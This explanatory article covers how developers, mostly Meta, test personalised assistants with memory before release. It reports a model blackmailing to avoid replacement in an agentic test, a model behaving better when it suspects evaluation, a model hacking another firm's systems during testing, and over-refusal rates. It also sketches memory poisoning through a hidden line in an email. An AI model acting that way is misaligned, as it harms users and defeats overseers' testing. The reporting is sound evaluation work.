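# How frontier AI developers test personalised models before release

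## What is a personalised model, and what is tested before release?

A personalised model is an AI language model that answers the same request differently for different people, because the product around it supplies information about the person asking. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI can all work this way. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) test new models before releasing them. With personalisation, those tests have to cover more, because an answer that suits one user may be wrong, or even dangerous, for another.

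Suppose two people each type "What should I have for dinner tonight?" The first mentioned weeks ago that she is vegetarian and lives near San Francisco. The second once said that he likes Thai food, and he is spending the week in Singapore. For each user, the model receives the developer's general instructions, then a line or two about that user's food preferences and location, then the question. Without those lines, the input would be the same for both people. Testers call the model's answer to that shared input the stateless baseline, and they compare personalised answers with it.

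OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, contains a real pair of this kind. In both cases, the user asked in the same words for take-out that was still open that night. With an out-of-date memory that still placed the user in Singapore, ChatGPT listed places open there at 5:19 on a Sunday morning. With an updated memory, it listed restaurants near the user's home in Portola Valley, California.

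### How information about a user reaches the model

The simplest way to personalise a model is through the conversation itself. In *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Sampson and Bogen (2025) give the example of a user who asks for restaurants and adds that she lives in Chicago's Wicker Park. The product keeps that detail available by sending earlier messages, in full or in summary, to the model with each new one. The context window, which holds all this text, has limited space, and details that exist only there usually disappear when the user starts a new conversation.

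Settings last longer, because a user can write a standing instruction once and the product attaches it to every chat. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters for this on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans, according to *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026). Account details such as age, language and location are settings too. The product may add them to the model's input or apply them outside the model, for instance by filtering what a young user sees.

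With long-term memory, the product itself writes down facts or summaries, stores them outside the model and feeds some of them back in later conversations. ChatGPT has two versions of this, a list of separate saved memories and a broader summary that a background process compiles from past chats and keeps revising. Claude saves individual topics during the conversation. Some systems compress a person's behaviour into a long string of numbers, which Sampson and Bogen call user modelling. They warn that it can be hard to find out which traits such a profile has captured, let alone show them to the user.

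Connected accounts bring in far more material, including mail, calendars, photos and viewing history. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Gemini 3 can take in one million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore finds the relevant pieces and condenses them until they fit, a method it calls context packing. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches recent emails for the hotel booking, checks past restaurant reservations for the user's preferences, and uses the results to answer.

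The last route changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Sampson and Bogen report that developers mostly do this for a field of work or a segment of users, though training on one person's history is conceivable. Google keeps personal data out of this route, at least directly. Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of the Gemini app, explained in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) that Gemini can look up a licence plate in a user's photos without training on the photo. Google does train on some prompts and responses, and OpenAI may do so where the user's settings allow, but many people share the resulting models.

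Two users of the same version of an assistant therefore normally get the same weights, and their answers differ mostly because the model is given different text. Testers can easily simulate a user by putting an invented profile where the stored facts would go and then asking the question.

The products combine these routes differently and change them often. The table shows how they worked in the second half of 2026 and draws mainly on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and product pages from Google.

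| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | Saved memories; summary drawn from past chats | Topics saved during chats; search of old chats on paid plans; separate memory for each project | Past chats |
| Other material | Files in the user's library; connected apps such as Gmail | Tasks run in the cloud by Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer work | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history, Search and Maps data |
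| Ways to stop it | A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Pausing memory | Switching the feature off for one chat |

Meta AI also has a memory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* quotes Meta's example from January 2025, in which a user turns down an omelette because she is vegan and Meta AI takes this into account when it later suggests recipes.

### The four steps of memory

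The system handles a remembered fact in four steps. It records the fact, stores it and keeps it up to date, retrieves it when it is relevant, and uses it in the reply. Each step can fail even if the other three work.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates failures in the first two steps with examples about food. Writing fails when a user says "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" and the system records only "allergic to peanuts", which loses the severity. Storage fails when the system keeps a record that Dan likes pizza after he says he now hates it, or when it rejects the new fact that he likes burgers because it treats this as contradicting the record about pizza. Retrieval can fail when the allergy is stored correctly but a search prompted by the word "dinner" returns something else. Even with the allergy in its input, a model can still recommend a dish that contains peanuts.

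Sometimes the system deliberately doesn't save a fact. Claude does not store health topics by default. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will take into account in later meal plans only if the user has switched on memory for sensitive topics. If Claude suggests a recipe containing wheat flour in a later conversation, that is a memory failure when the setting is on but expected when it is off, so a tester has to know the setting before marking the answer.

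The final answer rarely shows which step went wrong. One of the known faults Venkatachary lists for Gemini is recommending a steakhouse to a user who said "I don't usually eat steak" a week earlier. The system may have failed to save the correction, kept an older record of steak dinners alongside it, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it but given it too little weight. Venkatachary adds that ambiguous prompts often trigger the fault, which is consistent with a retrieval problem but does not prove one.

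Researchers can find the step that caused a wrong answer by correcting one step at a time. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this with a small system that remembers both text and images, replacing each step's output with a correct version and checking whether the answer became correct. They could trace 394 of 467 wrong answers to a particular step. Of those 394, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing to memory, 10% in updating it and 38% in the answer itself.

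Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested all nine combinations of three ways of writing memories and three ways of retrieving them, using 1,540 questions for each. Retrieval failures caused wrong answers on 11% to 46% of the questions, depending on the combination. Failures to use a relevant memory after retrieving it stayed between 4% and 8%. The first range does not measure retrieval alone, because it also includes cases in which the stored record had too little detail to support an answer, which is a fault in how the memory was written.

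Both studies found that retrieval is a large source of error, but Garg and colleagues' results suggest that writing to memory matters too. Their tests include facts that hold only under a condition, such as a character who draws maps only after a negotiation. On the harder version of these tests, all four memory systems they tried cut or altered details that the answer needed. Storing whole conversations word for word removed that kind of error but made scattered facts harder to find. These were open-source or experimental systems, so the percentages cannot be assumed to apply to ChatGPT or Gemini.

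### The bare model and the deployed system

Much of the processing for memory happens outside the model that writes the reply, so it matters whether a developer tested the bare model or the deployed system. The bare model is the language model alone. The deployed system is what people use, and it adds instructions, filters, memory and tools. Pasting an invented profile into the bare model's input tests whether the model uses facts sensibly, but not whether the product would have saved those facts correctly or found them again a month later.

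Several deployed systems can also use the same bare model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers a model that powers the Meta AI assistant and is also available to outside developers, who can add their own instructions and tools. If another company builds a recipe app with the model, the app's users depend on whatever memory and safeguards that company has built, so a good test result for Meta AI is weak evidence about the app.

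A pre-release test takes place while the developer can still change the product or hold it back. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes such a test and presents it as evidence supporting the decision to launch. Its preparedness assessment covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. These are mainly dangers to the public, so an assistant can do well on the assessment without anyone having checked whether it handles one person's allergy or medical history properly.

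Monitoring begins once people are using the system. It covers real histories, which are longer and messier than any profile a tester is likely to invent, but it catches a bad answer only after a user has received it. Google relied on both testing before release and monitoring when it connected Gemini to users' apps. Woodward wrote that Google had tested the beta extensively without eliminating mistakes, and asked users to mark bad answers with a thumbs-down. The first users were paying subscribers in the United States. Woodward also named faults that Google knew about but had not eliminated before release. For example, hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to treat a parent as a golf enthusiast when the parent only goes along for a son's sake.

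### Reliability, security and user protection

According to the opening sentence of Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), reliability, security and user protections matter more as AI becomes more capable and more personalised. These terms also serve as headings for the risks of a personalised system.

Reliability means that the system behaves correctly and consistently. Venkatachary describes a failure that Google calls "tunnel vision", in which a user who likes coffee shops asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one built around coffee shops. Every stored fact is true, but the model has applied one where it is barely relevant, and the stateless baseline would probably have produced a better itinerary.

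Security means that outsiders cannot turn the system against its user. Connected accounts make security harder, because anyone who can email the user can place text where the model will read it. For example, a restaurant could hide a line in a booking confirmation telling the assistant to recommend it from now on. If the model follows the hidden line, the attack is a prompt injection. It is also memory poisoning if the false preference is saved in the assistant's memory of the user, where it can distort dinner suggestions long after the user has deleted the email. Garg and colleagues cite two research teams that have mounted memory-injection attacks on systems of this type.

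User protection means that the system does not harm its user or expose their private information. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of an assistant that includes a user's health status in a message to a work colleague. No attacker is involved, and the information may be accurate. Product design can also expose users. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) recounts how Meta AI users found their highly private prompts posted to the app's "Discover" feed. Tests of the model alone could not have caught this, because the feed was not part of the model.

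Some failures involve both unreliable memory and physical danger to the user. For example, a system might shorten "deathly allergic" to "allergic" and later suggest a dish that may contain traces of peanut. The shortened record would pass a test that only counts how many facts survive in memory.

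## How does a model get from training to launch?

Before Meta releases a model, its staff list the dangers the model might pose, test unfinished versions, add safeguards and test again. They also try the model on a small share of users, and two executives sign off on the risk ratings. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a policy dated 7 April 2026, sets these rules. The safety report on Muse Spark, the model behind Meta AI, describes how the company applied them. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, so few of its steps depend on what Meta AI knows about the person using it.

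### Choosing which risks to test

Early in development, Meta's staff write down what they expect the model to be able to do, how they plan to release it and how much computing power it will need. They also evaluate comparable models, from Meta and other companies, to get an early estimate of the risks. Meta has no fixed list of tests. If a model turns out to be good at coding, for example, testers normally then check whether it could help with cyberattacks.

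Staff and outside experts also hold workshops on how a model might contribute to a disaster, and they write down each route as a threat scenario. In one scenario, a small group with little training acquires the skills for complex chemical or biological work. Testers then look for the abilities a model would need in order to help.

Meta includes a risk in the framework only if it meets four conditions. The harm must have a plausible cause that testers can simulate, it must be large and devastating, it must be impossible to bring about today without general-purpose AI, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. An assistant that forgot a user's peanut allergy could cause the user's death, but the harm would not be on a large enough scale to qualify. An assistant that routinely flattered lonely users might harm many people, but too gradually to qualify. Meta leaves such harms to its other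 safety processes, which include a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company.

### How a risk rating can hold up a release

During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Meta evaluated checkpoints of Muse Spark at regular intervals, then evaluated the versions it was considering for launch, and assessed the model a final time before the broad release. It withholds some tests from the teams that train the model so that they can't tune the model to pass them.

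The first rating leaves safeguards out of account. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk place the model at one of three levels:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios, and Meta may release it.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to one of them. Meta may release it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", and only after testing that they work.
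- **Critical:** continuing to develop the model could itself contribute to a scenario, or its release would make one possible in a way that no safeguard can prevent. Meta must bring the risk within acceptable levels before it develops the model any further.

Meta rated Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risks. The model did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that an unprotected version would help someone make a weapon. The company therefore trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added filters, and set up systems to monitor users' activity over time for worrying patterns. It then tested the deployed system with BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could help someone develop biological weapons, and the system refused 98.0% of them.

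The framework's example minimum for that test is 80%, or 40% when testers use adversarial prompts, which are worded to get around the safeguards. Based on this and other evidence, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model. Meta itself wrote the definitions, set the minimum scores, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

Meta used to set stricter consequences for a bad rating. In the first version of its policy, the *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, it wrote that it would "stop development" of a model whose critical risk it could not reduce. The measure for a high rating was "Do not release". In 2026 Meta changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". It also made the upper ratings easier to reach. A model now has to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whereas the main standard used to be whether it would "uniquely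 enable" one. Because both the standard and the consequence changed, Muse Spark's "high" rating does not show that the old policy would have blocked it.

Muse Spark also came close to a limit on the Agentic Misalignment test. In this test, a model manages email at an imaginary company and learns, for example, that the company is about to replace it. It can prevent this only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of 234 runs, plus or minus about five percentage points. The framework's example of an acceptable maximum is 50%, although that limit applies only to models that have reached certain levels of ability. Meta considered the result irrelevant to the assistant as it then worked, because Meta AI did not act on its own in this way. Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta also offers to outside developers for building agents, scored 1.1% in July.

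Cybersecurity ratings changed over the same three months. Under the framework, a model stays at "moderate or lower" if, with ten attempts at each simple hacking challenge, it solves fewer than 75% in every category. Models that do better go on to harder tests, such as breaking into a defended network, and Meta treats them as "high" until those tests are complete. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench, a public set of challenges, on its first attempt, and Meta rated its cyber risk "moderate or lower". Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9%, and in its July report Meta could no longer rule out a "high" rating for the model without safeguards.

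These tests can do damage. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had made changes to those systems. The model had reached the internet because of an error in setting up the test environment, and Irregular, the outside firm working on the test, denied that there had been a "sandbox escape", according to Cyber Daily.

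### The versions Meta tested

Meta tested Muse Spark in several forms, and a result for one of them may not hold for another.

| Version | What it includes | What a test of it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | The model without alignment training, so it rarely refuses | The most the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard |
| Bare model (Muse Spark) | The finished model, without the product's instructions or filters | How the model behaves as trained |
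| Meta AI Instant | The product in its default chat mode, with its instructions, tools and safeguards | What most users would have met at launch |
| Meta AI Thinking | The same product in the mode that reasons at greater length | What users of that mode would have met at launch |

Testers use the helpful-only version to check for dangerous knowledge. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a virus, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The helpful-only version, which has no alignment training, will usually try to answer. Its score is a good guide to what the safeguards have to block, but not to what an ordinary user would see.

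For tests of behaviour, such as honesty and sycophancy, Meta mostly used the bare model, with much shorter instructions than those in Meta AI. The company wanted to know how the model behaved before the product steered it. This makes sense for comparing models, but it doesn't fully show how the assistant behaves, because the product's instructions can change the answers.

A model can behave worse once it is built into a product. On DeceptionBench, which includes requests for help deceiving someone else, the bare model went along with 1.6% of single requests and Meta AI with 5.3%. When another program kept pressing for the deception over several turns, the rates were 1.9% for the bare model and 2.5% for Meta AI. But Meta AI did better than the bare model on sycophancy.

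Safeguards can also make an assistant less useful. The bare model wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while Meta AI refused 17.6% of them in Thinking mode and 30.3% in Instant mode. But on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate fell from 8.0% for the bare model to 5.1% for Instant. A tester could not have predicted either change from the bare model's scores alone.

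Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Meta accessed the competing models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through their developer APIs, which lack some of the instructions and safeguards in the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps. When Meta compares scores for Meta AI and Claude Opus 4.6, it is therefore comparing a finished product with something closer to a bare model.

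Meta's results for the product also describe only how it behaved around the time of launch. Meta warns that it may update the system behind Meta AI often, and an update to the product's instructions could change the false refusal rate even if Muse Spark stayed the same.

Meta's description of the tested product mentions its instructions, its own tools and its safeguards against misuse, but not memory or a user profile. Meta AI could already personalise its answers when Muse Spark arrived, but the description does not indicate that testers gave the product a history of past conversations. Without that history, a test in either mode is close to testing the product with a new user.

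### When the model notices the test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. In its written reasoning, the model called scenarios "alignment tests", sometimes named Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because someone was checking.

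Meta then used another model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. The summary of Meta's report says such signs appeared in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. The detailed analysis gives lower figures, 17.6% and 1.0%, with a similar gap. The rate was highest on DeceptionBench, at about 36%. Meta suggests that the training data may have included information about the public tests, or that the internal tests may have looked more realistic.

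Suspicion matters only if it changes what the model does. Meta compared the samples in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion with those in which it did not, and found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations. (The detailed analysis puts the total at 10 and prints results for nine.) All three were public tests, and the model did better on each of them when it was suspicious:

- On AbstentionBench, which contains questions that have no answer, it correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when suspicious and 57% otherwise.
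- When a question referred to a missing image, it invented an answer 14% of the time when suspicious and 32% otherwise.
- On IHEval, which tests whether a model puts the developer's instructions above conflicting ones from a user, it scored 0.87 when suspicious and 0.82 otherwise.

The effect on the overall scores may be small. Suspicion appeared in only 100 of Muse Spark's 1,178 AbstentionBench samples, and leaving those out would lower the model's score from about 59% to 57%. The comparison also does not prove that suspicion caused the better answers, because questions that look like tests may be easier to get right.

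When Meta found no effect, it sometimes had too little evidence to rule one out. In the sycophancy test, Muse Spark voiced suspicion of being tested in 3 of 1,319 samples, far too few to show whether suspicion makes it less inclined to agree with users. Three samples could hardly have distorted the overall score, so voiced suspicion is not a good reason to doubt that result. All these rates are minimums, because a model can also recognise a test without writing so.

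In Meta's internal tests for dangerous abilities, the model almost never said it suspected it was being tested. Meta concluded that evaluation awareness had not affected the decision to launch. It acknowledged, however, that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make its results as a whole look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

### From a few users to everyone

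Meta gave early checkpoints of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its products' users before it had finished assessing the model. Before this step, which it calls a controlled deployment, Meta made a preliminary assessment of the catastrophic risks and switched on the chemical and biological safeguards. Muse Spark 1.1 also went to a small group of outside users before its launch.

A small rollout limits how many people a fault can affect. It works best for catching faults that appear within one conversation. Some memory faults, such as an old preference the system never updates, take longer to develop, and a brief trial might end before anyone runs into them.

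Before the broad release, Meta AI also had to pass tests of ordinary content safety. Meta's testers sent it requests in many languages and in dozens of categories, including violent crime, child safety and self-harm. Another model, which Meta had checked against human judgements, judged whether each answer broke Meta's rules. Meta sets its own maximum for the violation rate, the share of answers that break the rules, based partly on how competing assistants perform. It applies stricter rules for users under 18. It reports that Meta AI met the requirements in every category.

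An outside team of human testers also looked for ways around the safeguards and found a handful that worked. Meta blocked most of them in the product before launch.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then signed off on the risk ratings, after consulting Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Under the framework, they can also ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. In September, Meta similarly held back the most intensive reasoning mode of a new model for additional safety testing, but released the model with the modes that were already available, according to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

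After launch, automated systems check live conversations for unexpected problems because, as Meta says, no set of tests is exhaustive. The Muse Spark report describes this monitoring as a way to notice when the product starts to break its safety rules more often. Many personalisation errors, such as an unsuitable restaurant suggestion, would not show up that way because they break no content rule.

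Developers can turn users' corrections into tests for the next model. Meta built one test from real conversations in which an earlier version of Meta AI had misunderstood a vague request and the user had corrected it. Meta treated the correction as evidence of what the user had wanted, then checked whether new models could work this out from the original request. Muse Spark met 71.2% of the resulting criteria. Some requests depended on earlier parts of the conversation, so the test comes closer to personalised use than most other tests in the report.

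### How the other developers compare

Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes what developers' safety frameworks have in common. These frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. They also set thresholds at which a developer must assess a model further, add safeguards, or pause or restrict its work. Meta's process follows this pattern. The Forum notes that the details vary from company to company.

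Companies that use the same test don't always run the same set of tasks. Meta ran Muse Spark on all 40 Cybench challenges, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 37 of them. On CyScenarioBench, a harder test of hacking skills, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on an earlier version with 11 scenarios, and Meta ran Muse Spark on 10. Small differences between the published scores are therefore weak evidence of which model is more capable.

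### When memory arrives separately

Developers often change an assistant's memory without releasing a new model, and the existing system card may not cover the change. Meta's framework allows this. Meta publishes a new report when it trains a new model from scratch, when an update uses substantially more computing power or pushes a model over a risk threshold, and when a change makes a model materially better at something relevant to catastrophic risk. The framework's examples of such changes include new tools, automated research, and the ability to handle images or speech, but not memory. Meta can also publish a report at other times, but a model with smaller changes normally keeps the rating of the model it is built on.

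Under these rules, Meta could give an assistant a year's worth of memories without having to publish a new report, as long as the memories did not make the model more useful for something like building a weapon. The change would still go through the company's general risk review.

A new version of a model may not go through every test again. For a variant that reasons at greater length, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* describes a "targeted subset" of the earlier tests. Meta chose the tests most relevant to stronger reasoning and carried over the existing safeguards. Running fewer tests saves work when the change is narrow, but the developer has to know in advance which results the change could affect.

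When a developer releases a memory feature on its own, it may publish an announcement instead of a system card. Google's launch announcement for Personal Intelligence included Woodward's brief remarks about testing it, and OpenAI presented its June 2026 changes to ChatGPT's memory in a post with before-and-after examples. These examples show what the feature is meant to do, but don't measure how often it fails.

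Meta AI, by contrast, had a memory feature more than a year before Muse Spark, so the new model had to work with it. A new model may give an old memory more weight than its predecessor did, or use it in answers where the earlier model would have ignored it. To catch these changes, testers would have to give both models the same stored facts and compare their answers.

The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 makes such a comparison less likely to appear in Meta's published results. Meta concentrated on the version it offers to outside developers, who can connect the model to the widest range of tools. It treated that version's risk as an upper limit on the added risk in its other products, including Meta AI. This is a cautious choice for cyberattacks and weapons, because a model with more tools can do more damage. It does not work for mistakes about individual users, because outside developers get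 the model without the facts that Meta AI has stored about its users.

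## Why is a model that adapts to its user harder to test?

To catch mistakes about individual users, testers have to give the model facts about users, and even a short list of facts has more possible combinations than anyone could test. Twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user is vegetarian, has a peanut allergy or is under 18, have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, because each extra fact doubles the number. A developer with 1,000 test requests would need 1,000 runs to try them with no information about the user, but about a billion to try them with every combination.

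Real user profiles contain free text, dates and places, so there are too many possible combinations to test them all. Testers have to choose which users to try, either deliberately or at random.

### Choosing profiles by design

Many failures depend on only one or two facts. A peanut recipe is dangerous because of a single allergy, whatever else is true of the user. Testers can make use of this by checking every pair of facts in all four combinations: both true, both false, and each true without the other. Eight profiles are enough for all twenty facts if testers build them like this:

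- In the first profile, every fact is false.
- Each fact is true in exactly four of the other seven profiles, and no two facts have the same four. There are 35 ways to pick four profiles out of seven, which is more than enough for twenty facts.

Any two groups of four profiles out of seven share at least one profile, and that profile has both facts. Because the groups differ, each fact also appears without the other. The first profile has neither. Running 1,000 requests on these eight profiles takes 8,000 runs instead of a billion.

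The eight profiles can still miss a failure that occurs only when three facts are true of the same user. Suppose a model recommends a dangerously strict diet only to users who are under 18, want to lose weight and train every day. Every pair of these facts appears in at least one profile, but if no profile has all three, the model will pass the test.

The US standards agency NIST found that one or two factors cause most failures in ordinary software, and that nearly all failures involve six or fewer (*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*). NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. Covering every combination of six yes-or-no facts about a user takes at least 64 profiles, which is still practical. But a language model may not fail in the same pattern as ordinary software. It can also answer the same request differently each time, so one good answer for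 a profile doesn't show that the next will be good.

### Choosing profiles at random

Testers can also draw profiles at random and estimate how often the model fails. If it fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 runs, that limit is 0.1%, which would still allow 10,000 failures a day in a product that handles ten million conversations daily.

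An average can also hide a failure that always affects the same people. If the model fails only for one user in 1,000, a test with 1,000 random profiles has about a 37% chance of including none of those users (0.999 to the power of 1,000). With 3,000 profiles, the chance falls to 5%. But if testers use their 3,000 runs to try 30 requests on each of 100 profiles, the chance is about 90%. Even when the sample includes an affected user, testers have to ask a question that triggers the failure.

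If testers already suspect that a group is at risk, they can write a profile for it instead of relying on random sampling to include it. Random sampling is useful for the groups that nobody thought of.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, that the system stays the same throughout and that the grader detects every failure. Above all, they assume that the test profiles resemble real users and occur in the same proportions. If no test profile describes someone who shares an account with a parent, even a million runs without a failure would not show how the model treats such people.

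### Why a list of facts is not enough

A model's memory of a user changes as they use the product, so a test on the first day misses these later changes. The benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) simulates them over weeks and months. For example, a simulated user might gradually lose interest in a favourite film director. The three-month version has 1,991 sessions per user and about 1,171 memory operations, such as adding or updating a fact.

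The order of events in a user's history matters too. A user who gave up meat and later went back to it needs different dinner suggestions from one who did the reverse, though both histories contain the same two events. Ten events can happen in 3,628,800 different orders. Longer histories also contain more outdated facts, and the way a product stores them can make the model use those facts more often. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, with either the full text of past conversations or notes from a memory system called A-Mem. The notes improved the model's average accuracy, but on one group of tasks they raised its use of outdated memories from 56% to 65%.

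A new model also uses memories that older models wrote. If testers create fresh memories with the new model, they miss any fault caused by using another model's memories. They could instead adapt a method from *MemSyco-Bench*, in which one model wrote the memories and several others used them to answer. To make the test realistic, developers would need to keep memories that their older models wrote.

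### Why graders need to know the user

A model that adapts to its user is harder to test because testers need to know about the user to judge its answers. For example, a tester who sees only a recipe with peanuts can't tell whether it was dangerous without knowing if the user is allergic. *PSG-Agent* (2025) makes the general point that the right safety judgement of an agent's behaviour can change drastically with the user's profile, even when the request is the same. Graders also need the profile to notice when a model brings up irrelevant facts about the user, which *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) rates on a five-point scale.

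Even users can be inconsistent when they judge answers on matters of taste. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four unidentified models, then score and rank them. People gave their top rank to the model they had scored highest in only 68.8% of trials. Developers therefore can't expect a test of whether answers suit their users to agree perfectly with those users' judgments.

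### Why developers can't simply use real histories

Real histories would solve many of these problems, but they are private. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a compromise in which, before release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used automatic labelling to count replies that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. Testers would need about 35,000 runs, all without a violation, to rule out a rate that low.

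OpenAI checked the method on the previous model, and the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rare problems. It used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models, and it left out conversations with images or other media. People who refuse may have more sensitive conversations than those who agree. The method also can't show how a user would have responded to the new reply, because the conversation ends there.

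### Comparing answers with and without user information

Testers can find out what personalisation changes by running each request twice, once with the user's information and once without it. OpenAI used a narrow form of this method when it changed only the user's name and compared ChatGPT's answers across two genders and four races and ethnicities. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that other information about a user probably matters too.

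Testing a model on the same questions with and without memory can reveal faults that an overall score would hide. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) takes the questions a model answers correctly without memory and measures the share that change, once memory is added, to a wrong answer favoured by the user's history. If a model answers 80 questions correctly without memory and 12 of those answers change in this way, the rate is 15%.

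*Memadapter* (2026) reports a similar comparison using only accurate, relevant memories. Adding them cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The questions came from benchmarks designed to expose this weakness, so the drop is probably much larger than in everyday use. But it shows that true memories can still cause errors, so testers can't rely only on checking whether a memory is true.

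A personalised model should sometimes depart from the baseline answer, so testers have to judge whether each change was right. If the user is allergic to peanuts, for example, a dinner suggestion that contains them should change, and leaving it the same would be dangerous. Personalisation can help as well as harm: in one comparison in *CASTLE* (2026), student profiles improved the safety scores of all six models. Testers also need to run each version several times, because two answers can differ by chance.

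Comparing a personalised model with a baseline can mislead if the two differ in anything besides the user's information. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a model about relationships every day for five days. One group's model remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile from a survey, and a control group's had neither. After the first session, the memory group reported following less of the advice than the control group, although their model had no earlier sessions to remember. The personalised models also had extra instructions on how to tailor their answers, which may explain the difference.

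Extra text can change a model's answers even when it contains nothing about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Profiles drawn from those conversations increased excessive agreement the most, but some models also agreed more when given invented context unrelated to the user.

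A third run with someone else's profile helps separate the two effects. *Less Is Personal* (2026) found that giving a model a user's profile made it better at predicting what that user wrote, and that more than half of the improvement remained when the profile was replaced with one from a similar user. Comparing only with a stateless baseline would have made the whole improvement look like a benefit of knowing the individual.

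### How well do invented users match real ones?

Invented profiles are cheap to produce, don't expose anyone's private information and let testers change one fact at a time. But a tester who writes a profile to check whether the model takes an allergy into account is likely to state the allergy clearly, whereas a real user might have mentioned it once in a complaint about a restaurant.

Testers can also have a second model play the user over many sessions, so that the product builds up its own memory. *MemAudit* (2026) had 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, ask an assistant for ordinary help, then tried to reconstruct all 1,550 characteristics from what the assistant had stored. Because the researchers had invented the users, they knew the right answers, which is rarely possible with real people.

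This works only if the simulated users behave enough like real ones. They can be useful for comparing products. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play their participants, the simulated users as a group ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants had. In *SimGym* (2026), simulated shoppers correctly predicted 77% of the time whether a change to an online shop would make real shoppers add more or fewer items to their carts. This fell to 42% when the researchers removed the simulated shoppers' memory of the session.

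Simulations of individuals are much weaker. In Kirk and colleagues' study, a simulated user chose the same favourite model as the person it was simulating in only 32.3% of trials, when guessing would give 25%. This is a serious weakness for testing personalisation, which is supposed to suit the individual. The study used GPT-4o, which is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Simulated users tend to make the test too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, using the same 165 customer-service problems and the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes, while people left details out and lost their temper.

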